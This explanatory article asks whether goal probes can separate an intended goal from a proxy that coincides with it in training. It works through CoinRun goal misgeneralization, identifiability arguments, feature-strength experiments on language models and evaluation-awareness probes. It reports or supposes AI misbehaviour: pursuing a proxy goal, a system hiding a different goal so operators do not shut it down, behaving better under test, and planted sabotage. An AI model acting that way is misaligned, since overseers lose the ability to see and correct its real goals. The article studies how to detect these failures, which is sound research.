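# Can a probe tell an intended goal from a proxy that always coincides with it in training?

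## What is a goal probe, and when do target and proxy coincide?

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to predict some property. Researchers train the probe after the network has been trained, using examples whose correct answers they already know, and then apply it to new cases. A goal probe uses the activations of an agent, a system that chooses actions, to predict what goal the agent is pursuing.

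People who work on AI safety want goal probes because an agent's behaviour can be equally good evidence for two different goals. A probe's training data can be ambiguous in the same way. The intended target is what the designers meant the agent to pursue, and a proxy is something else that goes with it in training. If the two always appeared together while the agent was learning, examples from that period have the same labels for both, so it is unclear which of them a probe trained on those examples has learned to detect. The video game CoinRun is an example simple enough to write down in full.

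### The coin at the end of the level

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun as a test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. Taking the coin earns a fixed reward, and there are no other rewards. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character.

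A program generates the levels from seed numbers, so the supply is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues wanted such a supply so they could measure how far agents overfit to the levels they train on. After training on only 100 levels, agents with one of their network designs scored about 99% on those levels and 67% on new ones. With an unlimited supply, they scored about 98% on both training and new levels, which is almost perfect generalization by the usual standard. But the new levels came from the same generator, and the coin was at the far right in every one.

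In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a later version of the game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this version as having the same layout, with saws, pacing enemies and chasms as the obstacles. In the training levels, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random accessible spot and let the agent play with no further training. It still got through the levels competently, but generally went past the coin and on to the end.

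Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated this result at DeepMind. The web page of clips for their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows an agent that dodges the monsters, skips the coin and eventually runs out of time with a reward of zero. In a separate replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent ends up jumping against the right-hand wall for ever, with the coin visible behind it.

It is less clear whether the agent ignores the coin completely. An agent that only runs to the right will still hit some coins by accident, so both teams worked out what would happen if the coin were invisible. Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards over 1,000 episodes. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced the agent in the original experiment.

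### Goal misgeneralization

In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy instead of the intended target. It differs from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues show an ordinary breakdown in the same game, caused by a change in the image's contrast.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behavior: it maximizes some reward function, or it is a device, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. For a trajectory τ, the record of one run, A(τ) is the average probability of τ over all candidate reward functions, and D(τ) is the average over all candidate devices. A policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, misgeneralizes its goal if A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average in the new environment while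 the reward there is low. They tested this on trajectories they had constructed in a small grid world, where both averages can be computed. The computed probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for runs towards the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for runs that wandered at random until they reached one memorized path.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. This hardly matters in CoinRun, where the reward for an episode is either 10 or 0.

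Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system and add the condition that the system must still have the capabilities it would need for the intended goal. They also state that a system can meet their definition without having any internal representation of a goal. A goal probe is meant to detect something inside the agent that represents the coin or the end of the level, but an agent might behave as if it were pursuing the end of the level without having any such representation. In a forum post about the CoinRun project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described the proxy as "move right", which is a rule about actions and doesn't refer to any object or place.

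The conference paper on the CoinRun experiment came out in 2022, after an earlier public version. The agent was a network that learned one game from scratch. The experiment showed that the failure can happen and gave later researchers an example to study, but it doesn't show how often current systems fail in this way. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their own examples to display the failure, so these examples give little information about how frequent it is.

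### Activations, and how to fit a probe to them

When a neural network processes a picture, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers of the layer before it. The activations change with every input, while the weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

The CoinRun agent first processes the image through a stack of convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns. Their output goes to the actor, which chooses the next action, and the critic, which produces a single number estimating the reward still to come. In training, the actor learns to choose actions that do well by that estimate. So there are at least three places to look for a goal: the shared layers, the actor and the critic. Different parts can follow different proxies, as Langosco and colleagues found when they tested the actor and the critic separately.

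In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a linear classifier to the activations of each layer of a network. They compared these probes to thermometers because the probes take readings at many places without changing the network.

For CoinRun the procedure would go like this. One lets the trained agent play and saves a few thousand states, that is, single moments of play. For each state one records the activations at some chosen layer as a vector h. Then one attaches a label y, taken from the game's own records: say, y = 1 if the coin is in the part of the level where the agent is, and y = 0 if it is not. (The label comes from the experimenter. Nothing in the network supplies it.) Finally one looks for a vector of weights w and a constant b that make

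P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

agree with the labels as well as possible. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products, and the function around it squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can read it as a probability. "As well as possible" means that w and b minimize the average over all states of

−[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

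which is large wherever the probe is confident of the wrong label. Most people add a small penalty on the size of w. This is ordinary logistic regression, the two-class case of the formula in Alain and Bengio, and as they note the problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

The last step is to test the probe on held-out states, which the experimenter did not use to fit it. *Why2Speak* (2026), a fair example of current practice, probes a language model that has to decide whether to intervene in a situation. It uses penalized logistic regressions, scores them on held-out examples and compares them with probes fitted to shuffled labels. A probe that predicted which of five types of intervention was called for reached a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the model began to reason, compared with about 0.29 with shuffled labels.

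A probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes into an image classifier whose weights were still random, and the probes recognized handwritten digits with an error of about 2%. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) stresses that the score depends on the probe and the examples used to fit it as well as on the network, and that it can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. A probe that is a small neural network can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear formula can, but in experiments that Belinkov reviews, such probes were also more prone to memorize their examples.

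Researchers have already fitted probes for goals and plans. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict the behaviour of agents that visited places in a grid world, without labels for the place each agent was trying to reach. Linear probes could read the current subgoal from the network's activations, and their accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a two-layer probe on the language model GPT-OSS-20B predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

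### Why read a goal from the inside?

In CoinRun, one can quickly test which goal an agent learned by moving the coin and watching where the agent goes, without a probe. But this requires knowing that the coin is the thing to move. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. They give the example of an assistant that learned to arrange its user's social life before the pandemic, when "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same actions. Its developers would probably not have thought to test it under a lockdown, where the two goals differ.

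They also describe a harder case, in which two systems behave identically in training. One does the task as intended, while the other pursues a different goal but hides it because it knows its operators would shut it down if it showed this. Observing their behavior in training can't distinguish them. If we could tell from a system's internals which goal it was pursuing, we could choose between them before deployment.

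Probes appeal to safety researchers largely because they offer a way to separate a model's internal state from its overt behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes this as a common use in its survey of safety research, and cites work on audits that recovered hidden objectives researchers had planted in a model. Companies now audit models before release and test those audits. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists, for January 2026, a trial of whether the company's pre-deployment audits catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly.

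### The two-by-two grid

Suppose someone wants to know, before anyone moves the coin, whether the CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. The generator builds each level out of sections, so two labels can refer to those sections. "Coin here" is true of a state if the coin is in the agent's section. "Level end here" is true if the agent's section is the last one. Together, the labels sort every possible state into four cells.

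| | Level end here | Level end not here |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin here** | Training: the final section of every level | Training: empty. After the move: the agent passes a coin halfway along |
| **Coin not here** | Training: empty. After the move: the agent is at the end wall and the coin is behind it | Training: every earlier section |

The two labels agree on the diagonal of the grid (top left and bottom right) and differ off it. Training fills only the diagonal. The top right cell is empty because the generator always puts the coin at the end. The bottom left cell could have held moments after the agent took the coin, but taking the coin ends the episode.

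The two labels agree in every training state partly because they are defined by section. Had they been "coin visible" and "wall visible", they might have disagreed in a few frames, because the coin lies just to the left of the wall and could scroll into view slightly before it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations in which the proxy and the true goal diverge "proxy-distinguishing", and proves that ordinary training to maximize average reward is susceptible to goal misgeneralization if such situations are rare enough. They never occur in CoinRun training. Data that contain off-diagonal examples are called decorrelated. Adding such data to the agent's own training, by moving the coin in some levels, makes goal misgeneralization less likely.

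When someone fits a goal probe on training states, the zeros and ones are the same whether the label is "coin here" or "level end here". Checking the probe on held-out states does not help, because they come from the same levels and the two labels match there too. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which grades the evidence for probes on a robot-control model, calls the result of such a check "weak decodability". This means that one can extract some signal that correlates with the property on inputs like those in training. On those inputs, a signal for the end of the level correlates perfectly with the coin.

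A goal probe would be most useful when nobody has thought of, or can stage, a situation in which target and proxy differ. But then the probe has no off-diagonal examples to learn from either. Can a probe tell an intended goal from a proxy that always coincides with it in training? If it can't do so unaided, what would have to be added? And would a probe that did separate the two reveal which one the agent pursues?

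## Why can no probe trained on such data tell the two labels apart?

Suppose a researcher wants two probes for the CoinRun agent, one for "coin here" and one for "level end here". For n training states, she saves the activations h₁, …, hₙ at some layer and gives each state two labels, cᵢ for the coin and eᵢ for the level end. She fits one probe to the pairs (hᵢ, cᵢ) and the other to the pairs (hᵢ, eᵢ).

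In the training levels, cᵢ = eᵢ for every state, so the list of pairs with coin labels, C, is identical to the list with level-end labels, E. A fitting procedure F takes such a list and returns a probe, so F(C) = F(E). If F uses random numbers, the same seed gives the same probe for either list, and over many seeds both lists give the same distribution of probes.

In off-diagonal states the two labels differ, so any yes-or-no answer the probe gives is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracy as a coin probe and its accuracy as a level-end probe on these states therefore add up to 100%, so if one is 90%, the other is 10%.

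### How far the proof reaches

The argument holds for any F. A linear formula, a deep network, a different loss, a penalty on large weights and an average over a hundred probes are all choices of F, and each gets the same input for both labels. Moving to another layer changes the activations, but in the same way for both labels.

Held-out scores don't help either, and Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain why for classifiers in general. They consider all functions whose average error on the training distribution is below some small number ε. Any two of these functions make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so fresh samples from it give no reason to prefer one. A researcher who chooses the probe's layer or regularization penalty by held-out score therefore makes the same choice for both labels.

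Adding "level end here" as a second label and asking for a probe that predicts the coin without relying on the end of the level would not help, because the second column of labels is a copy of the first. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses this case for image classifiers trained on what it calls a diagonal dataset, such as one where each shape always has its own colour. It concludes that the problem is unsolvable without further information, and adds that conference papers often claim to have solved it, usually with the help of a hidden ingredient.

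The proof assumes only that the labels agree in the states she saved. A sample of 5,000 independently drawn states would miss every state where the labels differ about 61% of the time if such states made up one in 10,000.

The agent's own training has a similar gap. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives the agent a training signal against pursuing the proxy. This condition differs slightly from the one in the proof. For example, a game might continue after the agent takes the coin, and the only route to the end of the level might run through a coin halfway along. An agent that heads for the end would also get the coin, so training would do nothing to discourage it. Yet the labels "coin here" and "level end here" would differ in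 the middle section, and a probe could learn the difference from the agent's own training states. The probe's training data can therefore separate the target from the proxy even when the agent's training signal doesn't, although in CoinRun neither separates them.

### The Bayesian form

We can put the same argument in terms of evidence. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the labels record the coin, H₂ the hypothesis that they record the end of the level, and D the labelled training states. Bayes' rule gives

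P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour H₁ over H₂. Both hypotheses predict the same label for every state in D, so the ratio is 1. It stays at 1 even if the labels contain mistakes, as long as both hypotheses assume the same error rate. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, so odds of three to one in favour of the coin are still three to one after a million states.

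Watching the agent play in training can't tell the two goals apart either. Langosco and colleagues write the probability that an agent pursues a reward function R, given a trajectory τ, as proportional to p(τ | R) times the prior probability of R. A common choice is to make p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. If reaching the coin and reaching the end give the same reward, every run through a training level earns the same total under both reward functions, so only the prior separates them.

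### Labels that differ by a constant

This problem can arise even when the labels aren't identical. Suppose the researcher wants to read positions, and her two labels are the agent's distances, in tiles, to the coin and to the end wall. If the coin is always one tile before the wall, the second label is always the first plus 1. The two datasets then differ, so the probes trained on them may differ too.

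With the usual method they differ in an uninteresting way. Ridge regression chooses weights w and an intercept b to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Adding 1 to every label y and 1 to b leaves each term unchanged. The best w therefore stays the same, and only the intercept moves. This relies on leaving b out of the penalty, which is standard practice. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University give this very reason for it, namely that adding a constant to the labels would otherwise change the solution. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that with least squares one can subtract the averages from the data beforehand and forget about the intercept.

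The two probes' outputs then differ by exactly one tile in every state, including states where someone has moved the coin twenty tiles back from the wall. At most one of the probes can be right in those states.

With a penalized intercept or a nonlinear probe, the two probes might differ in a less simple way, but we still couldn't learn anything about coins from the difference, because anyone could have produced the wall dataset by adding 1 to each label in the coin dataset, without looking at the game.

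### What the proof leaves open

A probe trained on such data can't tell the two labels apart even if the network represents the coin and the end of the level separately. Suppose an idealized layer has two activations, u and v, where u is 1 when the coin is in the agent's section and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 in the last section and 0 elsewhere. In training, (u, v) is only ever (0, 0) or (1, 1). A probe that puts all its weight on u detects the coin perfectly, and one that puts the same weight on v detects the end of the level perfectly, but both give the same answers on every training state. Because the two labels are also identical on those states, both probes fit either label equally well.

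Tracing the network's computation might also show which of the two the agent pursues, for example, if the actor used v and ignored u. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it only limits what the labels can contribute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data among the main challenges for probing in general.

The proof also doesn't imply that the probe will be wrong. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) has useful terms for this. It studies a language model trained on small programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the start and end of each run but not the steps between. Different rules for what the commands do can fit the same text while implying different intermediate positions. The paper calls an intermediate value "bound" if all the rules that fit the training data imply the same value, and "free"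 if they imply different ones. Jin and Rinard say that fitting a probe on bound cases and testing it on free ones measures inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner choose among solutions that fit equally well.

For the CoinRun researcher, the training data determine the label where the goal and the proxy coincide, but not where they differ. A probe may still happen to be right where they differ. Jin and Rinard found that their model's representations generalized to new sequences of actions. They could check this because they had built the grid world themselves and knew the right answers for the cases their training data left undetermined.

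The proof has three premises. First, all the labelled examples lie on the diagonal, where the two labels agree. Second, the procedure takes only activations and labels as input, so it doesn't use the meaning of the word "coin". Third, nobody has a reason, independent of the data, to expect one answer rather than the other. Any method that separates the two labels has to violate at least one of these premises.

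Extra data would break the first premise. In an example from Lee and colleagues, all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. The label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would reveal whether the task is to classify animals or backgrounds. They also describe a method that breaks the second premise, in which a person looks at which region of a training picture each candidate classifier relies on and picks the one that relies on the animal. This needs no new labels, but the person must be able to recognise the animal. To break the third premise, one would have to justify a prior. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that machine learning in general needs either additional assumptions or more varied data, such as several environments or counterfactual examples, because the training objective doesn't constrain behaviour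 outside the training distribution.

### The same problem with rewards

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have long known a version of this problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the problem into two parts.

They call one part representational. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, never changes which behaviour is best. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states acts exactly like one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), in every possible environment. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, since the two lists describe the same incentives in different units. (They also count a more awkward case here. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so no observation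 can ever exclude that the agent is indifferent.)

The other part is experimental. Here two reward functions really differ, but the observed behaviour is optimal under both. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can separate these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

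The ambiguity between coin and level end is experimental, and Langosco and colleagues make this connection for goal misgeneralization. The ambiguity between the distances to the coin and to the wall is also experimental, but this is harder to see because the two distances differ by a constant in training, which looks like a harmless change of representation. A constant added to a reward stays the same in every environment, whereas the gap between coin and wall changes if someone moves the coin.

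More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. Different environments can help. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any rules of movement between d states can determine the rewards to within ε, apart from the representational ambiguity, and that the number of experiments needed grows only as log(d/ε). In their simulations on 10 by 10 grids, the experimenter could only build walls and the largest reward was 10. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward still averaged more than 5.

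This result is encouraging for anyone who can build environments that separate the intended goal from the proxy. But goal probes are attractive for cases where nobody knows what change to the environment would do that. The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally.

### Doesn't simplicity settle it?

One might object that the proof's standard is too strict. Every learning method has to go beyond its data, and a preference for simple functions is a large part of why machine learning works. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes this point about ordinary generalization, where new examples resemble the old ones. On this view, we could fit the simplest probe and trust it.

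In the layer with two activations, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because the classes are perfectly separated and larger weights always fit better. As *Ridge Regularization* notes, a small penalty on squared weights resolves this. If the training set has equal numbers of states at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the penalized fit gives u and v equal weight, and the probe returns a probability of exactly one half on off-diagonal states. If the network instead encodes the coin as 0 or 2, the same penalty favours u, because a smaller weight on it has the same effect, and the probe follows the coin in all four cells of the grid. If v has the larger scale, the probe follows the end of the level.

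So simplicity does pick a function, and sometimes even a good coin probe. But it picks the same function whether the researcher wrote "coin" or "level end" above the column of labels. What decided the matter in this example was the scale of an activation, and that has no obvious connection with what the game's designers wanted. (Which feature real probes follow is an empirical question.)

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue" has the same structure. An object is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems the simpler hypothesis, but a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention t to define green.

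Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so its inductive bias favoured colour over shape, although the two had always coincided in training. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and we can't tell that from the agent's preference for colour.

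*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reaches a stronger conclusion about inferring what people want from what they do. It drops the assumption that people behave optimally and splits a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. The same behaviour then fits a person who wants R and plans sensibly, and one who wants the opposite of R and plans perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these two descriptions are about equally complex, and that some absurd descriptions, such as one in which the person is rewarded for whatever they do, are simpler than the sensible one. Observing the person in more environments need not help. They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. Their result concerns behaviour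 rather than activations, and it depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, which they admit nobody has defined. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the simplest account will be the one we would recognize as correct.

A probe's simplicity could be evidence that it follows the intended target if simple probes had usually done so in the past. Suppose researchers had fitted probes to 100 other agents, separated target from proxy in each case, and found that the simplest probe followed the target 80 times. For a new agent of the same sort, they could reasonably start with odds of four to one that the simplest probe follows the target. Fitting the probe would not change those odds, and establishing them would have required data from all 100 earlier agents in which target and proxy differed.

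## Which of the two does the probe follow once they come apart?

A probe fitted on CoinRun's training states still produces an output when someone moves the coin away from the end of the level. The training labels can't determine that output, because they are the same whether they stand for the coin or the end of the level, so it must depend on the activations and the fitting method. For a layer with only two activations, we can work out the output exactly.

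### A coin probe that follows the wall

Let c be +1 if the coin is in the agent's section and −1 if it isn't, and let w be the same for the end wall. Suppose one activation equals a·c and the other equals b·w, so that a and b measure how strongly the layer encodes each feature. A linear probe with weights p and q then gives the score

p·a·c + q·b·w

In training c = w, so the score matches the label exactly whenever p·a + q·b = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair with the smallest p² + q² is p = a/(a² + b²) and q = b/(a² + b²), which gives the score

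(a²c + b²w) / (a² + b²)

Now take a = 1 and b = 3. The weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and every training state gets the correct score of +1 or −1. But a state with the coin and no wall scores (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, and a state with the wall and no coin scores +0.8. The researcher labelled her data "coin", but her probe follows the wall because the wall moves the activations three times as much as the coin does, so a given weight on the wall has three times the effect.

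If the training set has equal numbers of both kinds of state, a ridge or logistic penalty of any strength leaves the weights in the ratio a to b. Changing the penalty's strength makes the scores larger or smaller, but the probe still follows the same feature when the two disagree.

Many researchers rescale each activation to the same spread before fitting. In this example, that would make a and b equal, so both off-diagonal states would score 0. But a real network can encode a feature in many activations. If nine activations encode the wall and one encodes the coin, all at the same scale, the smallest-norm probe gives each activation a weight of 0.1, and the state with the coin and no wall again scores −0.8.

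The coin is still easy to find in the layer. If c and w varied independently, the coin would account for only a tenth of the variance in the two activations, yet a probe with weights (1, 0) would detect it without error. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how much readability and prominence can differ. They passed the two coordinates of points in a square through a fixed random transformation and then through a network 1,024 units wide. With an untrained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, although the coordinates accounted linearly for only about a fifth of the variance in the network's output. When they trained the network to predict the coordinates, the share rose to 78%, or to 99% with a strong penalty on large weights. The probe's score was the same in both cases. So details of training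 can change a feature's prominence without changing its readability.

### Measuring the strength of 37 features

Experiments published in August 2026 tested which feature probes follow in a real language model. The researchers chose 37 binary features of a text passage, such as whether it is in Spanish or English, whether it contains code, whether it hedges its claims and whether it states something false. They then paired features so that the two always coincided in training but not in the test. For language and code, one training class was Spanish code and the other was English prose, while the test passages were Spanish prose and English code.

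The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build full grids for 663 of them. They trained once on each diagonal of every grid, for a total of 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and another checked that each passage had the right two features. The researchers averaged the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, over each passage and fitted a linear probe to the averages. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model itself, adjusting its weights until it answered with the letter of the right class.

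In each contest they measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature over the other on the test passages, as log-odds averaged over the two off-diagonal cells. They then fitted a single number for each feature, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts this margin, as in chess ratings. To test the scheme, they estimated the strengths from all pairs but one and predicted the winner of the remaining pair. The prediction was right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuned models. With probes, if one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 99.7% of the time.

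For probes, a feature's strength is close to what a and b stand for in the coin example. The researchers measured how far each feature shifts the average activations, balancing the other feature to cancel its contribution. Features with a larger shift were stronger. This held even for odd features such as text entirely in capitals or a random string inserted once.

A short derivation in the write-up explains why. Suppose the coin adds a vector d₁ to the average activations and the wall adds a vector d₂. On the diagonal the two always appear together, so the averages of the two classes differ by d₁ + d₂, and a strongly penalized linear probe points roughly in that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a state with the coin and no wall sits at (d₁ − d₂)/2. Its score is therefore

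(d₁ + d₂)·(d₁ − d₂)/2 = (‖d₁‖² − ‖d₂‖²)/2

The terms that contain both vectors cancel, so the probe follows whichever feature has the longer vector, even if the two vectors overlap. With a = 1 and b = 3, the vectors have lengths 2 and 6, and the result is −16, which has the same sign as the −0.8 above. The formula is only approximate for real activations, where features don't simply add together.

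Predicting which feature a probe will follow requires knowing the two lengths separately. Diagonal data give only the sum d₁ + d₂, and any way of dividing that sum between coin and wall fits the data. The researchers could measure each shift because they had passages from all four cells. Their ranking might still be useful for other models, since it was almost the same in four others, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. But it covers features of text, and no comparable ranking exists for coins and walls in a game.

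### Safety-relevant features lose

Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest. So a probe trained to detect lies will probably detect style instead if the lies in its training data are all in one style and the truths are all in another.

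The researchers tried several things that might have helped the weak features. Probing other layers considerably changed how some features ranked. Language, for instance, was weak in the middle layers and strong near the first and last. But lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI stayed near the bottom at every layer. Results were broadly similar in the larger model Qwen3.6-27B, although harmfulness did better against other features.

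They also made the losing features more extreme, for example by filling a passage with absurd falsehoods. In one contest, lying coincided with an emotional tone in training and truth with a flat one. The test passages included an emotional but accurate account of the human skeleton and a flat account of the tides in which every sentence was false. The classifier sorted both by tone with high confidence. Across all pairs, making the losing feature more extreme moved the probes' margins by only 0.22 nats on average (a nat is a unit of log-odds), whereas clear-cut contests had margins of 5 to 20 nats. It changed the winner in one of 663 probe contests. The margins of fine-tuned models moved by about 3.7 nats.

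Telling the system which feature to use seems a more direct remedy. The researchers put an instruction before each passage, for example to classify it by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which they had previously favoured the other feature. At 27 billion parameters, this worked even when the named feature was lying.

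The instruction had little effect on the probes. The model had processed it before the passage, so it could have changed the passage activations that the probes used, but they barely changed. The instruction affected the model's answer much more than its representation of the text. This fits the second premise of the proof, that a probe receives only activations and labels. However, these activations were averaged over the passage, and a probe at the point where the model is about to answer might do better. Activations at that point were a better guide to what fine-tuned models learned. The size of a feature's shift there had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its strength in fine-tuning, compared with 0.63 for the passage average.

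An automated research system ran many of the experiments, and the researchers rate the quality of the work slightly below that of an ordinary mid-project update from a research training programme. They read the system's reports and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. They think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, and give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, which they checked only lightly. Some confounds may also remain, because a predictor based only on word counts picked the winner about 67% of the time. The researchers attribute that result to some features, such as language, having distinctive vocabularies. The link between activation shifts and probe strength is easier to trust than the exact ranking, because the algebra gives an independent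 reason to expect it.

### Do evaluation-awareness probes detect the exam format?

In those experiments the researchers planted every correlation on purpose. An unplanned one turned up in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Tests are misleading if a model behaves better in them than in use, so several groups have tried to detect this recognition with probes. They usually contrast questions from published benchmarks with messages from ordinary users, but the benchmark questions also differ in format, since many are multiple-choice or follow a rigid template.

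Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context (test or ordinary use) from format (exam or casual) with a two-by-two design. The exam-format tests were benchmark questions from three well-known collections, and the casual ordinary messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. For ordinary requests in exam format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For casual tests, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. She fitted one linear probe on the usual contrast, exam-format tests against casual ordinary messages, and another on all four cells, both at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

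| Share of prompts that the probe classed as evaluation | Usual training (diagonal only) | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark dialogue, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classed almost all reformatted user requests as evaluations and none of the casual benchmark lines. When format and context disagreed, its labels nearly always matched the format. The results were almost the same at the other layers Devbunova reports.

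She also ruled out some simpler explanations. In the training contrast, she matched the lengths of user messages to those of the benchmark questions. When she rewrote user messages in a formal, academic tone without the exam format, the probe still classed almost none of them as evaluation, so it wasn't detecting formality. In an early version, some rewritten questions accidentally contained answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe flagged from 55–70% to about 94%.

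The second probe's success shows that the network holds enough information to do better than the usual probe, but it is less certain that this information is about being tested. All the "deployment" prompts, rewritten or not, originally came from ShareGPT, and none of the "evaluation" prompts did. The second probe could therefore have learned to recognize what ShareGPT users ask about. Its held-out test prompts came from the same sources, so they can't rule this out. Devbunova acknowledges that the casual benchmark cell is also a weak stand-in for a test, because a reader may not be able to tell from a dialogue's opening line that it comes from a test. The clearest evidence against the usual probe is therefore its reaction to reformatted user requests. Devbunova studied only linear probes on one model, and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

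A larger check of the same kind of probe found more hidden proxies. The direction of such a probe is the difference between average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that announce ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six wordings of each announcement and paired them in all 36 ways, with identical task texts. Directions from the same wordings but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings, and nearly all the rest was specific to the phrases used to announce testing or ordinary use.

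This is like the sum d₁ + d₂, where d₁ would be the part due to the idea of being tested and d₂ the part due to the phrase that expresses it. A researcher who uses one pair of phrases obtains only the sum, and the choice of pair can change a study's conclusion. Across four sizes of the same model, the correlation between a probe's score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this trend, and both results fall within the range that Noël obtained.

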